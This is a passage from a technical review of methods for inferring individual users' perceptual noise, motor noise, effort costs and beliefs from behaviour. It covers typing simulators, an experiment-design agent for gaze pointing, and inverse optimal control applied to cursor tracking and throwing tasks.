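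On the real typists, the network with the literature prior predicted behaviour better than the one with the flat prior on 8 of 12 measures. The flat prior did better on average typing speed and all three measures of backspacing.

### Confident estimates from a wrong model

Backspacing was a problem for both networks. Replacing parameter values from the literature with individually inferred ones reduced the error in average typing speed from 6.8 to 1.8 words per minute, but increased the error in the average number of backspaces from 0.8 to 2.1 per sentence. People in this online study pressed backspace about twice per sentence, so the new error is about as large as the quantity itself. Moon and colleagues suggest that the model links some aspects of behaviour in ways that real typing does not. If so, no values of the three parameters can match all of those aspects at once.

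This mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data is called misspecification, and it affects both the estimate and its stated uncertainty. Suppose a user's speed suggests k = 0.08 and their backspaces suggest k = 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.01. If the model treats these estimates as independent, Bayes' rule combines them into 0.12 with a standard error of 0.007. The combined estimate is more precise than either one, though neither supports it. The two estimates differ by almost six times what chance would normally produce, but the posterior doesn't show that they disagree.

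Exact inference has this problem too. A network makes it worse, as in the menu refit, because it was trained only on simulated users. If none of them produced a particular combination of speed and backspaces, even the width of the network's posterior is an unreliable measure of uncertainty for that combination. With ABC, the analyst would at least see that the smallest discrepancy was still large.

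One way to detect such cases is to compare a real user's encoded data with those of the simulated users before looking at any estimate. A user whose data lie far from all of them is unlike anyone the network was trained on. Another way is a posterior predictive check. Like the menu refit, it compares simulated with real behaviour, but it uses many draws from the posterior instead of a single estimate. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* applied this check to three experiments on decision-making. The fits reproduced the main effects, but in one experiment the predicted response times were off by 110 milliseconds on average.

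Some mismatches are easy to build into the model. The same paper assumes that a small share of trials, about 2% on average under the prior, are random responses unrelated to the task, and the network estimates that share for each dataset. This would help with a typist who is interrupted mid-sentence, but not with one who corrects errors in a way the model lacks, because that affects most sentences. Moon and colleagues mention multi-round inference, in which the analyst uses a first posterior as the prior for another round of training. This can reduce the network's own error for a particular user, but researchers have to change the model to fix a systematic mismatch like backspacing.

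### More ways to make a typing error

Later typing models have done this. CRTypist adds a working memory whose certainty about the typed text decays as e^(−λt), where t is the time since the user last checked the text. With λ = 0.2 and time in seconds, certainty is 67% after two seconds and 37% after five. A user with a poorer memory has a larger λ and has to look up more often. The model takes the screen's pixels as input, so it can type on keyboards it was not trained on.

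*Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) built on it with a model called Typoist. In the earlier models, errors came only from an inaccurate finger. Typoist's simulated user can also forget to type a letter, tap a key twice, swap two letters, or read a typo without noticing it. The table compares the models with 30 Finnish participants typing with one finger.

| | Words per minute | Backspaces per sentence | Glances at the text | Gaze on the keyboard |
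|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 70% |
| 2021 model | 25.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 87% |
| CRTypist, 2024 paper | 28.9 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 71% |
| CRTypist, 2025 paper | 30.2 | 4.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Typoist | 26.3 | 3.4 | not reported | not reported |

CRTypist's figure of 71% for gaze on the keyboard is good evidence for the model because the model was not fitted to it. It was fitted to backspaces, so its match there is weaker evidence. The two papers report different backspace counts for CRTypist on the same data, 2.4 and 4.3. Typoist improves on the second figure but not the first. Until someone explains the discrepancy, backspace counts are weak evidence that the newer model is better.

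Typoist's results raise doubts about the age finding. In a group of 15 people aged 67 to 89, the most common error was leaving out letters, at 10.8%, and Typoist reproduced this with a rate of 10.1%. Shi and colleagues attribute these omissions to forgetting. The 2021 model doesn't include such forgetting, so inference with it may attribute errors to the finger that are partly due to memory lapses. However, the typists in the online study were far younger, so lapses may matter less for them. The diagnosis of forgetting is also uncertain, because a tap that lands between keys also leaves out a letter, and because Typoist has six parameters for different kinds of error while the data for this group consist of five averages.

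Typoist's fitting procedure adjusts both the user's parameters and the settings of the reinforcement-learning algorithm until the simulated typing resembles human typing. The algorithm's settings don't describe any limit of the user. The approach of Lewis and colleagues was persuasive because the scientist chose the policy without looking at the behaviour to be explained, and Typoist partly loses this advantage by fitting the algorithm's settings to that behaviour.

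CRTypist and Typoist were also a step back in one respect, because they use Bayesian optimisation to find a single best set of parameters for a group. They give no posterior and no separate estimate for each of a thousand people.

The newest model in this line, from *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry Design* (Li and Feit, 2026), covers word suggestions. It adds a parameter for how well the user can spell and another for how much they like using suggestions. The second is part of the reward, so the simulated user gains from picking a correct suggestion even when it saves no time. This makes the model more realistic but brings back the problem of telling preferences from limits, since a person who often picks suggestions may enjoy them or may be a poor speller. Word frequency could help separate the two, because spelling mistakes in the model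 depend on how common a word is. A poor speller should rely on suggestions mainly for rare words, while someone who likes them should also use them for common ones.

### One network for many models

Each of these additions would require a new inference network under Moon and colleagues' method. CogFormerV2, the network in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, avoids this for one class of models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The network receives the data and a grid of ones and zeros. Each column stands for a parameter, such as caution, and each row for something that might influence it, such as time pressure. A one means that this version of the model includes that influence. Training used a different random grid for each simulated dataset, so the network learned to estimate whichever influences the grid includes.

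Training took about a day on one graphics processor. The network covers 14.6 billion versions of the model, but the 192 million simulated datasets can have included at most 1.3% of them, so it has to generalise to the rest. It loses little accuracy across three families of models, where the typical error in its estimates was 0.049 to 0.082 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.043 to 0.075 for networks trained on a single version. For a family absent from its original training, the error was 0.134 even after some extra training, compared with 0.076 for dedicated networks.

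None of these models involves typing, and none needs reinforcement learning to find a policy. A typing version would need a near-optimal policy for every combination of mechanisms as well as every set of constraints, which is much harder to train. But with such a network, an analyst could estimate k for the same thousand people with and without memory lapses in the model and see at once whether the correlation with age remains. If it disappeared, the analyst would still have to find out which version was right, for instance by recording whether older typists skip letters or miss the keys.

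## Gaze pointing: choosing the trials that reveal the constraints

The thousand typists copied whatever sentences the online study gave them. More sentences would have been enough to estimate their speed–accuracy bias precisely. But when two constraints affect every recorded trial in the same way, more data don't help, and the analyst has to change the trials. Keurulainen and colleagues trained a program to choose the trials for users who point at targets with their eyes, where two kinds of noise are easy to confuse.

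### Two reasons for a miss

Suppose a user's first eye movement towards a small target in peripheral vision lands beside it. The eyes may have missed the point the user aimed at, or the user may have aimed at the wrong point because peripheral vision is blurred. An eye tracker records only where the eyes landed, so it can't distinguish these two errors on a single trial.

In the model, eye-movement noise has a standard deviation of m × A, where A is the length of the jump. The noise in the perceived position of the target has a standard deviation of

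v × D − k × w + c

where D is the target's distance from the centre of gaze and w is its width. Both kinds of noise grow with distance, but only visual noise depends on the size of the target.

Suppose two users are looking for a small target 10 degrees away. User E has eye-movement noise of 0.8 degrees and visual noise of 0.6 degrees, and user F has the reverse. If both aim their first jump at the spot where they think the target is, their landing points spread around the target by √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 degree in each case. If both kinds of noise are proportional to distance, moving the target to 20 degrees doubles the spread for both users. On a screen where every icon is equally small, an analyst therefore can't tell the two users apart from their first jumps, however many are recorded.

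A larger target makes it easier to distinguish E from F. If it reduces visual noise by 0.4 degrees, the spread falls to 0.82 for E and 0.72 for F, because E's misses come mainly from unsteady eyes, which a larger target doesn't steady. If the target is large enough to reduce visual noise by 0.6 degrees, the spreads are 0.80 and 0.63, and the analyst needs about a third as many jumps as with the 0.4-degree reduction. Changing the distance can also help when the constant c matters, since c makes up a larger share of the error for nearby targets.

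### How the simulated user finds the target

The simulated user makes its first jump before it has seen the target, so it guesses based on where targets tend to be. After each jump it gets a new reading of the target's position and averages this with its previous estimate, giving more weight to the less noisy one, as in the calculation of α for the typists. If the user reads the position as 10 degrees from far away, with a standard deviation of 2, and then as 12 degrees from closer, with a standard deviation of 1, its new estimate is 11.6 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

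Each jump takes a fixed time plus a time proportional to its length. If the target is 10 degrees away and the eyes stop 1 degree short, they travel 9 degrees and then 1 more, or 10 in all. If they overshoot by 1 degree, they travel 11 and then 1 back, or 12 in all. Both cases take two jumps, so overshooting is slower. A user with noisy eye movements therefore does best to aim short, as people do, and the size of the undershoot is further evidence of how noisy those movements are.

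### What a trial is worth

Choosing trials to learn as much as possible is called optimal experimental design. The usual measure of a trial's worth is its expected information gain, the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty about the constraints on average:

EIG(d) = H(θ) − average of H(θ | y, d) over the possible outcomes y

where d is the trial, for instance a target of a certain size at a certain distance, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an analyst thinks that a user is equally likely to be E or F, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose both would hit the small target 30% of the time. Neither a hit nor a miss changes the odds, so the trial is worth nothing. Now suppose that E would hit a large target 60% of the time and F 90%. A hit makes F 60% likely, and a miss makes E 80% likely. The average entropy afterwards is 0.91 bits, so the trial is worth 0.09 bits.

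Real constraints are continuous, and the analyst would have to compute a posterior for every possible outcome of every possible trial while the user waits. Picking the most informative next trial each time can also produce a poor series of trials.

To see why, suppose you are measuring an unknown curve along a line of length 1, and each measurement tells you about the points near it. The remaining uncertainty is the average distance to the nearest measurement. The best place for a single measurement is the middle, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.25. If you can then add a second, the best place for it is a sixth of the way from either end, which leaves 0.167. If you had known from the start that you would have two measurements, you would have taken them at a quarter and three quarters of the way along, which leaves 0.125.

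Keurulainen and colleagues ran a test much like this, with two measurements of a random curve. The one-step method took its first measurement in the middle and ended with an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.081 for their program, which had learned to plan both. The gap can be larger in longer experiments. In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a standard problem, locating two hidden sources from noisy measurements. Choosing measurements at random gained at least 5.2 units of information, optimising them one at a time gained 5.3, and a network trained on whole series gained 8.9. Approximations in the one-step method may explain some of that difference. The one-step method also took 147 seconds per run, compared with 0.03 for the network.

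### The Analyst

Keurulainen and colleagues call their program the Analyst. Like the simulated user, it learns by reinforcement learning, but its actions are experiments. The method has three phases.

1. Train one policy for all simulated users, as in the mouse-pointing studies.
2. Train the Analyst on simulated users whose constraints it can't see. It chooses a target's size and distance, observes what the user does, and then gives an estimate of the constraints together with its choice for the next trial.
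3. Run the trained Analyst on a new user.

The reward in the second phase is the negative of the estimate's absolute error, summed over the constraints. If the true values are 0.3 and 0.6 and the Analyst estimates 0.4 and 0.5, the reward is −0.2. The training program can calculate this because it created the user. The Analyst is rewarded after every trial and maximises the total, so it can benefit from picking a trial that reveals little by itself but makes later ones more useful.

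This reward leaves out expected information gain. Keurulainen and colleagues argue that information gain assumes perfect inference from the data, whereas the Analyst has to rely on its own imperfect estimates, so it should learn to pick trials that it can interpret. But the Analyst returns only one number per constraint, with no indication of how uncertain that number is. Two later methods, *JADAI* (2025) and one by Huang and colleagues, avoid this by training the policy that picks trials together with a network that returns a posterior. Huang and colleagues' method gives a reward whenever a trial raises the probability that the posterior assigns to the true values. Summed over a series of trials, these rewards give a lower bound on the information gained, so a precise but wrong posterior is not rewarded.

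Before turning to pointing, Keurulainen and colleagues tested whether the Analyst uses earlier outcomes. It had to estimate θ from yes-or-no answers, where the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^−(d + θ)) and the Analyst chooses d. When d + θ is far from zero, the answer is nearly always the same and gives little information about θ. The informative values of d are those near −θ, but θ is unknown at the start. The mean squared error was 2.0 when the Analyst received each answer before choosing the next d, 6.3 when it received the answers only at the end, and 14.4 when d was random. Planning in advance therefore cut the error by more than half even without feedback, and feedback cut the remaining error by about two thirds.

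### Three pointing tasks

In the first pointing study, the Analyst had to infer movement noise from only each trial's total time, the final position, and the target's location and width, without data on the individual jumps. The R² between true and estimated movement noise was 0.80 when visual noise was low, 0.77 when it was higher and 0.54 when it was highest. With low visual noise, the Analyst mostly chose large, distant targets. As visual noise increased, it moved them closer, where the user could see them better and more of each miss was due to movement. This only partly made up for the visual noise, since R² still fell.

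The second study addressed the confusion by giving the Analyst every fixation and having it estimate eye-movement noise, visual noise and the fixed time per jump together. R² was 0.84, 0.76 and 0.99 respectively. So the two kinds of noise can be told apart, at least in this model, from only four trials per user.

The Analyst did this with small, distant targets. The example of users E and F, which seems to contradict this choice, used only the first jump. A small, distant target takes several jumps to reach, so one trial yields more data. The later jumps probably also help separate the two kinds of noise, because visual errors average out in the user's memory over several looks, while each jump adds a new movement error. An analyst without an eye tracker would not have this advantage.

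In the third study, the user could press a key at any time to select the target. A fourth parameter, between 0 and 1, set how much the user gained from a correct press and lost from a wrong one, relative to the time spent. Users with a low value pressed early and made more errors. This parameter is part of the reward, so the Analyst had to separate a preference from three limits. Its estimates of all four parameters were clearly related to the true values but less accurate than in the second study, and its estimate of the preference was the least accurate. The Analyst again chose the smallest targets but varied their distance more. Keurulainen and colleagues suggest that a user who never hits the target reveals little about how much they care about hitting it.

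The user's preference could be separated from their limits here because the model allows only one preference, with a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about arbitrary rewards still applies to a user with other preferences, such as a dislike of moving their eyes far.

In all three studies, the trials the Analyst chose gave better estimates than random ones. Training took between three and nine hours on a laptop, and the trained Analyst picks a trial in milliseconds. But every user was simulated with the same model that the Analyst had trained on. The estimates may be less accurate for real users, since the mouse-pointing study estimated visual noise much worse for real users than for simulated ones.

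### Choosing the question, the task and the starting point

The best trials depend on what the experimenter wants to know. Huang and colleagues showed this with simulated observers who had to detect faint stimuli. To find the faintest stimulus an observer could detect, the network chose stimuli close to that level. To find how often the observer guessed or had a lapse of attention, it chose stimuli at the extremes. An observer who gets a very easy trial wrong was probably not paying attention, since poor eyesight can't explain the mistake. An established method that estimated all the parameters at once gave poor estimates of lapses, because it used its trials on the parameters that were easier to estimate.

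Sometimes a task can't reveal people's constraints because people with different constraints behave the same way in it. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated people who click to uncover rewards in a branching tree and then choose a path through it. There were six types of simulated people, who differed in how far they planned ahead and how many rewards they could remember. In a tree two levels deep, all six types behaved alike, so even exact inference identified the type only 17% of the time, which is chance. With five levels, it was right 88% of the time. Dubey and colleagues trained a network to predict which tree would be most informative, but the simple rule of picking the largest tree led to the same choice.

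An experimenter can use data from earlier participants when testing a new one. The network in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes these data as input and learns to ignore participants who don't resemble the current one. In a simulated detection task, data from five similar participants made the estimates more accurate from the second trial on, and data from five unrelated ones did little harm. The benefit shrank over the 30 trials as the person's own data accumulated. An early benefit would help the Analyst, which has only four trials, but Zhao and colleagues found that the network was worst at identifying misleading participants in the first few rounds.

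### Chosen trials with real people

Experimenters have chosen trials this way with people, but to measure knowledge and decision strategies rather than noise in the eyes. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) gave 200 people trivia questions and computed the expected information gain of every remaining question after each answer. They modelled the probability of a correct answer with the same S-shaped curve as in the Analyst's yes-or-no test, with ability in place of θ and difficulty in place of d. The program stopped when no remaining question was expected to be informative enough, which happened after an average of 9.9 questions out of 15.

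To see what the shorter test lost, Gautheron and colleagues replayed it on the answers of people who had taken all 15 questions. It kept 96% of the information about their ability with an average of 9.6 questions. The same number of random questions kept less, which is a more telling comparison than the one with the full test. The estimates from the short and full tests agreed closely (R² = 0.96), but partly because the tests share most of their answers. Gautheron and colleagues chose one question at a time without planning ahead. Planning could have added little, because the short test already kept most of the information, so it probably matters less for a quiz than for a task like finding hidden sources.

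The experiment by Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, is a closer parallel to separating two kinds of noise. They knew of no earlier study that had optimised an experiment for models without a computable likelihood and then run it on people. Their 326 participants chose repeatedly between three options, each of which paid out with a fixed probability. Psychologists usually set these probabilities to middling values, but the optimised experiment used extreme ones, such as two options that always pay and one that never does. Switching between two options that always pay doesn't change a person's earnings, so it shows how much they like to repeat or vary their choices.

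The first two rounds determined which of three models described a participant best, and the next three estimated that model's parameters. The optimised rounds left less uncertainty than the usual rounds. In all three models, they also made the estimates of different parameters less correlated within each person's posterior (p = 0.004 or lower). This is good evidence that choosing trials can separate parameters in real data, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right, since nobody knew the participants' true values.

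Which model fits participants best can depend on the experiment, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a fixed limit. A model of people who mostly pick the best option so far, with some tendency to repeat themselves, fitted 45% of participants best in the optimised experiment but only 14% in the usual one. A model of people who switch between hidden states fitted 18% best in the optimised experiment and 51% in the usual one. Valentin and colleagues had assigned participants at random, so the difference came from the experiments. They suggest that people may adapt their strategy to how reliable the rewards are, which none of the three models allowed for.

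Choosing trials can make a wrong model harder to detect. If the model is wrong about how people look at large, nearby targets, an Analyst that shows only small, distant ones will never collect the data that would reveal the error. *Step-DAD* (2025) lets a program retrain its policy during the experiment, but retraining with the same model would not correct this problem. Gautheron and colleagues recommend checking the model's predictions while the data come in, and including a few random trials among the chosen ones would make that check much stronger.

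To test the Analyst on people, an experimenter would need an eye tracker that feeds each fixation back to the program before the next trial. Keurulainen and colleagues say their software could do this without delay. The same people should complete an equal number of random trials, to show whether choosing the trials helps. Most importantly, the experimenter would have to measure the two kinds of noise separately. Visual noise could be measured with a task in which people judge the position of a spot without moving their eyes, and eye-movement noise with jumps to a target whose position they know well. If the Analyst had separated the two, its estimate of visual noise should match the noise measured in the first task better than that measured in the second.

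## Tracking a moving target: separating perceptual noise from effort

Researchers in Germany studied a simpler task than gaze pointing, in which a person uses a mouse to keep the cursor on a target that drifts around the screen. They compared the visual noise inferred from this task with a separate measurement from a standard vision test, which the same people had taken with the same target.

An analyst can't tell from the lag alone why a person's cursor trails behind a moving target. The person may see the target poorly and wait for more evidence that it has moved. They may also see it well but dislike the effort of moving, or wrongly expect the target to stay where it is.

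### The same lag from three causes

The usual model of this task is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) model, which comes from control engineering. In its simplest version, four things happen on every frame of the display:

1. The target takes a random step with standard deviation d.
2. The person sees its position with random noise of standard deviation σ.
3. The person adds K × (what they see − old estimate) to their old estimate. This updating rule is the Kalman filter.
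4. The person moves the cursor by L × (estimate − cursor), plus some motor noise.

The model is linear because each new position is a weighted sum of earlier positions and movements, and Gaussian because all the noise follows a bell curve. It is quadratic because the person minimises a sum of squares over all the frames:

(target − cursor)² + ρ × (movement)²

Here ρ is the cost of effort relative to the cost of being off target. Once the person has settled into the task, the best values of K and L are

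K = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4σ²/d²)) and L = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4ρ))

So K depends only on the person's vision and the target, and L depends only on effort. Engineers call this the separation principle.

Suppose the target drifts by about 1 pixel per frame. User G sees it with noise of 3.5 pixels and doesn't mind effort, so K is 1/4 and L is 1. User H sees the target perfectly but has an effort cost of 12, so K is 1 and L is 1/4. User J sees it with half as much noise as G and doesn't mind effort, but believes the target drifts only half as far as it does, so K is also 1/4. If the target jumps 16 pixels away, all three reduce the gap, on average, to 12 pixels on the next frame and to 9 on the one after.

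The cursor's jitter gives some further evidence. G's visual noise shakes the cursor by about 0.87 pixels per frame, and J's by half as much. But if H's motor noise is 0.87 pixels, G and H produce each cursor path with the same probability, so no amount of tracking data can distinguish them.

Changing how fast the target drifts distinguishes G from H. If it drifts twice as fast, G should trust new evidence more and close 43% of the gap per frame, while H still closes 25%. Most people presumably have some visual noise and some dislike of effort, and for them even a single condition is informative because the two kinds of error develop differently. A motor error starts to fade at once, since the person sees the cursor in the wrong place and corrects it, whereas a visual error can grow for several frames as the cursor heads for the wrong spot.

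### A likelihood without simulation

Control engineers call the inverse problem inverse optimal control. The analyst sees the target and the cursor but not what the person saw or believed, so the likelihood again requires a sum over every possible sequence of percepts. In the LQG model, that sum has an exact formula because the person's estimate is a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities. The analyst's uncertainty about the estimate is therefore also Gaussian, fully described by a mean and a standard deviation.

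In effect, the analyst runs a Kalman filter to track the belief that the person's own Kalman filter produces. Suppose the cursor is at 0, L is 1/2 and the motor noise is 1 pixel. The analyst thinks the person believes the target is at 10, give or take 2, so the cursor should move to 5, give or take 1.4. It actually moves to 7. The height of the predicted bell curve at 7 is this frame's contribution to the likelihood. The longer movement also suggests that the person probably believed the target was further away than 10, so the analyst revises that estimate to 12, give or take 1.4, before the next frame.

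For each candidate set of constraints, the program computes K and L, then goes through the recording once, multiplying together each time step's contribution to the likelihood. It doesn't have to train a simulated user, and it uses the whole cursor path, whereas the ABC fits of the menu model used only averages and spreads. Since the likelihood changes smoothly with the constraints, the analyst can also sample the posterior with standard gradient-based algorithms.

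### When noise grows with the movement

The noise in people's hand movements grows in proportion to the size of the movement, and in many kinds of perception it grows in proportion to the size of the stimulus. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) extended the method to this kind of noise.

The separation principle then fails because large corrections now create noise, so how hard to correct and how good the estimate is depend on each other. Emanuel Todorov had published an approximate solution in 2005, which alternates between improving K with L fixed and improving L with K fixed.

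The likelihood also no longer has an exact formula, because the motor noise is now a random number multiplied by the person's intended movement, which the analyst doesn't know, and the product of two Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian. Schultheis and colleagues replace this product, on every frame, with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. If the analyst estimates the intended movement as 10 pixels with a standard deviation of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of the movement, the variance of the noise is 0.2² × (10² + 2²) = 4.16, so the replacement has a standard deviation of 2.04 pixels.

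They tested whether the method could recover three costs from simulated arm movements: one for effort and two for still moving or accelerating at the end. The typical error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.766 for the ordinary LQG model, which ignores that noise grows with movement. Giving the ordinary model the correct average amount of noise reduced its error only to 0.702, so the variation in noise matters too. When they fitted recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets, movements simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the real ones.

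In these examples, Schultheis and colleagues inferred only the costs and treated the noise as known, reasoning that researchers usually understand a person's noise better than their costs. The same likelihood can be used to infer noise, but they didn't test in these examples whether it can separate noise from effort.

### Tracking compared with a standard vision test

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, inferred both perceptual noise and effort from tracking data that Kathryn Bonnen and colleagues published in 2015. Three people followed a blurry blob on a flickering, noisy background. The blob came in six widths, and the wider ones were fainter. Each person did 20 trials of 20 seconds at each width, or 40 minutes in all. They also took a forced-choice test with the same blobs, making a two-way judgement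 about position after each pair of brief presentations. Such tests are the standard way to measure perceptual noise, but they are tedious and can take hundreds of trials.

Bonnen and colleagues had analysed the tracking with a Kalman filter alone, treating the cursor as a direct readout of the person's estimate. Under that model, every lag and wobble counts as poor vision. Straub and Rothkopf compared it with three versions of the LQG model. The first adds motor noise and noise in seeing the cursor, the second also adds a penalty for effort, and the third also allows the person to have mistaken beliefs about how the target moves.

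On simulated data, the two models without an effort cost overestimated visual noise, and the Kalman filter alone did worst. The fullest model recovered its own parameters well. After two minutes of simulated tracking, its 95% interval for visual noise averaged 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. Earlier simulations of a forced-choice test gave a range of 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value after 800 trials, or about 20 minutes. Tracking is therefore at least ten times faster for the same precision, if people behave as the model assumes.

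The real data allow a check on that condition. Both models ranked the blobs much as the forced-choice test did, with correlations above 0.88 for every person. The table shows how many times larger the noise was when inferred from tracking than when measured by forced choice.

| Model | Five clearer blobs | Faintest blob | Five clearer blobs, as first published | Faintest blob, as first published |
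|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter alone | 3.46 | 5.87 | 1.73 | 2.93 |
| Fullest LQG model | 2.39 | 4.40 | 1.20 | 2.20 |

The published figures changed because of a programming error, which Straub and Rothkopf reported in a *Correction* (2024). The forced-choice test presents the blob twice per judgement, so they meant to divide the test's noise by √2 to get the noise of one presentation. Their code multiplied by √2 instead, which made the forced-choice noise twice as large as it should have been and halved all the ratios.

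They write that the correction doesn't qualitatively change their conclusions. That is true of the comparison between models, since leaving out effort, motor noise and mistaken beliefs still produces a larger bias. But an estimate 2.4 times too high doesn't agree closely with the standard measurement, as one 20% above it would have. The fuller model lowers the estimate for the clearer blobs by only about 31%. Tracking can rank stimuli by how hard they are to see, but on this evidence it can't replace a forced-choice test when the actual amount of noise matters.

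Some of the gap may come from converting between the tests. The forced-choice blobs stayed on screen for 15 frames, while the tracking model describes the noise in a single frame. Straub and Rothkopf therefore multiplied the forced-choice noise by √15, which assumes that people average perfectly over all the frames. If people average less well, the noise in a single frame is lower and the gap is wider. For someone who effectively used only five frames, a ratio of 2.4 would become 4.1. Forced-choice tests also disagree with each other, so they are an imperfect standard.

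The analysis also shifts every cursor path by 12 frames, or a fifth of a second, to remove the normal reaction delay. Modelling the delay explicitly made no appreciable difference to the fits. But the shift is the same for everyone, so the model may attribute an unusually slow reaction to poor vision or dislike of effort.

The fullest model described the tracking much better than the Kalman filter. On a standard summary of how the cursor's speed follows the target's speed, the fullest model correlated 0.86 with the real data and the filter 0.61. In a second experiment, three people followed a target with a finger while the researchers varied how fast it drifted. Straub and Rothkopf fitted each model five times, leaving out one drift speed each time. The estimated visual noise should be the same whichever speed is left out. It varied by 0.25 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) under the fullest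 model and 0.52 under the Kalman filter. Any two fits shared most of their data, which makes their estimates more alike, but this applies to every model.

### Effort or indifference

Nobody measured the three people's motor noise or dislike of effort separately, so those estimates have no outside check. The effort cost is also hard to interpret because behaviour depends only on its ratio to the cost of being off target, and doubling both leaves the behaviour unchanged. Someone who finds moving the mouse twice as unpleasant has the same ρ as someone who cares half as much about the task.

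This matters for the method's planned use with patients. *Study protocol TransTAM*, which covers research into emotional disorders, proposes to infer motor variability, effort costs and beliefs from a few minutes of tracking. It notes that people with major depression have a higher subjective cost of physical effort. A high ρ in a depressed patient would be consistent with that finding, but equally consistent with little interest in tracking the target. Paying for accuracy could help separate the two, since it changes the cost of errors but not the effort.

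A newer analysis of the 2015 tracking data casts doubt on another assumption. Straub and Rothkopf used one effort cost for all six blobs, so by the separation principle the control gain L has to be the same for all of them. The conference abstract *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026) describes a method that estimates the gains directly, without specifying a cost or assuming that the gains are optimal. The estimated gains fall as the target becomes harder to see. The abstract's preferred explanation is that the noise in people's own computations grows with their visual noise; even a little of this internal noise breaks the separation principle.

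If that is right, the LQG model leaves out one cause of cautious movement when the blob is faint, and fitting the model may misattribute that caution to worse vision. That would help explain why its estimate is furthest off for the faintest blob. Straub and Rothkopf had suggested noisy computation as a possible cause, along with people giving up on faint blobs or averaging over a longer time. Nobody has yet reported whether adding internal noise brings the tracking estimates closer to the forced-choice ones.

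The 2026 method recovers the parameters of simulated people to within 5% and fits several real people in under five minutes on a laptop. In exchange, it gives up a cost function, so an analyst who knows someone's gains with one mouse can't compute their best gains with a heavier one.

### Curved movements and a light across the room

Many movements aren't linear. When an arm bends at the shoulder and elbow, the same turn of a joint moves the hand by different amounts depending on the arm's position. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) use the fact that a curve looks almost straight close up. At each moment, they replace the true equations with the best straight-line approximation near the recorded position and then apply the LQG formulas.

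The evaluation used 100 simulated people or machines per task. Each had two costs and two kinds of noise, which had to be estimated from 50 movements. The comparison method attributes variable behaviour to randomness in the choice of action and does not model perception. The table gives the median error as a share of the true value.

| Task | With a model of perception | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
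| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

In a further example, a simulated person has to reach a spot in a dark room with a light on one side. The further they are from the light, the less certain they are of their own position. The best plan is to walk towards the light first, even if it is in the wrong direction, and then to the target. Someone who likes being near the light would take a similar path, so a method without a model of perception could mistake the person's need to locate themselves for a liking for the light.

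The simulated person had no preference for the bright side of the room. The new method inferred almost no preference and recovered the right amount of perceptual noise, while the comparison method inferred that the person wanted to be on the bright side. An interface designer could make the same mistake by concluding that a user who keeps opening a help panel likes it, when the user is only unsure what to do.

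All these tests used simulated behaviour. In the dark room, the simulated person planned with the same kind of straight-line approximation that the inference assumes, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for someone who plans differently.

### Undershooting from belief or from cost

Some tasks consist of a single response, such as throwing a bean bag at a target. The dynamics are simple, but the costs may not be quadratic. For instance, someone may mind overshooting more than undershooting, and then there is usually no formula for the best throw. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to find the best response for any combination of percept, noise, prior belief and cost. The network learns by trying responses and reducing their average cost, so it doesn't need to be given the right answers.

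Here the network models only the person's decision, and an ordinary sampling algorithm computes the posterior, whereas Moon and colleagues used networks for the inference itself. The analyst can change the prior over the parameters without retraining, as long as the new prior stays within the range the network has learned. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 samples for a typical set of 60 trials took 10 seconds.

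The fast sampler made it easy to see which parameters the data can't separate. Suppose two people throw at a target 10 metres away and both average 9 metres. One expects targets to be about 8 metres away and gives that expectation as much weight as what they see. The other expects 10 metres but saves effort by throwing 10% short. In the simulations, too, a throw could fall short because the simulated person expected nearer targets or because they disliked overshooting, and the posterior allowed many combinations of the two. Fixing either parameter at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

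Making the target harder to see can separate them. If the visual noise doubles, the first person should give their expectation 80% of the weight and throw 8.4 metres. The second still throws 9, because what they see and what they expect agree. Straub, Niehues and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. They could estimate both the belief and the effort cost precisely from 45 trials at each of two noise levels, but 90 trials at either level alone did not separate the two. The experimenter has to assume that the effort cost stays the same when the target is harder to see, and the 2026 tracking results call that kind of assumption into question.

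The paper also applies the method to people throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and producing a set amount of force, and compares seven cost functions. For the person shown from the force task, the inferred belief depended heavily on which cost function the analyst chose. For the person shown from the puck task, the data couldn't determine which cost function was right. An analyst who had picked a cost function for convenience would have reported a belief without noticing how much it depended on that choice.

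### Which interface tasks fit

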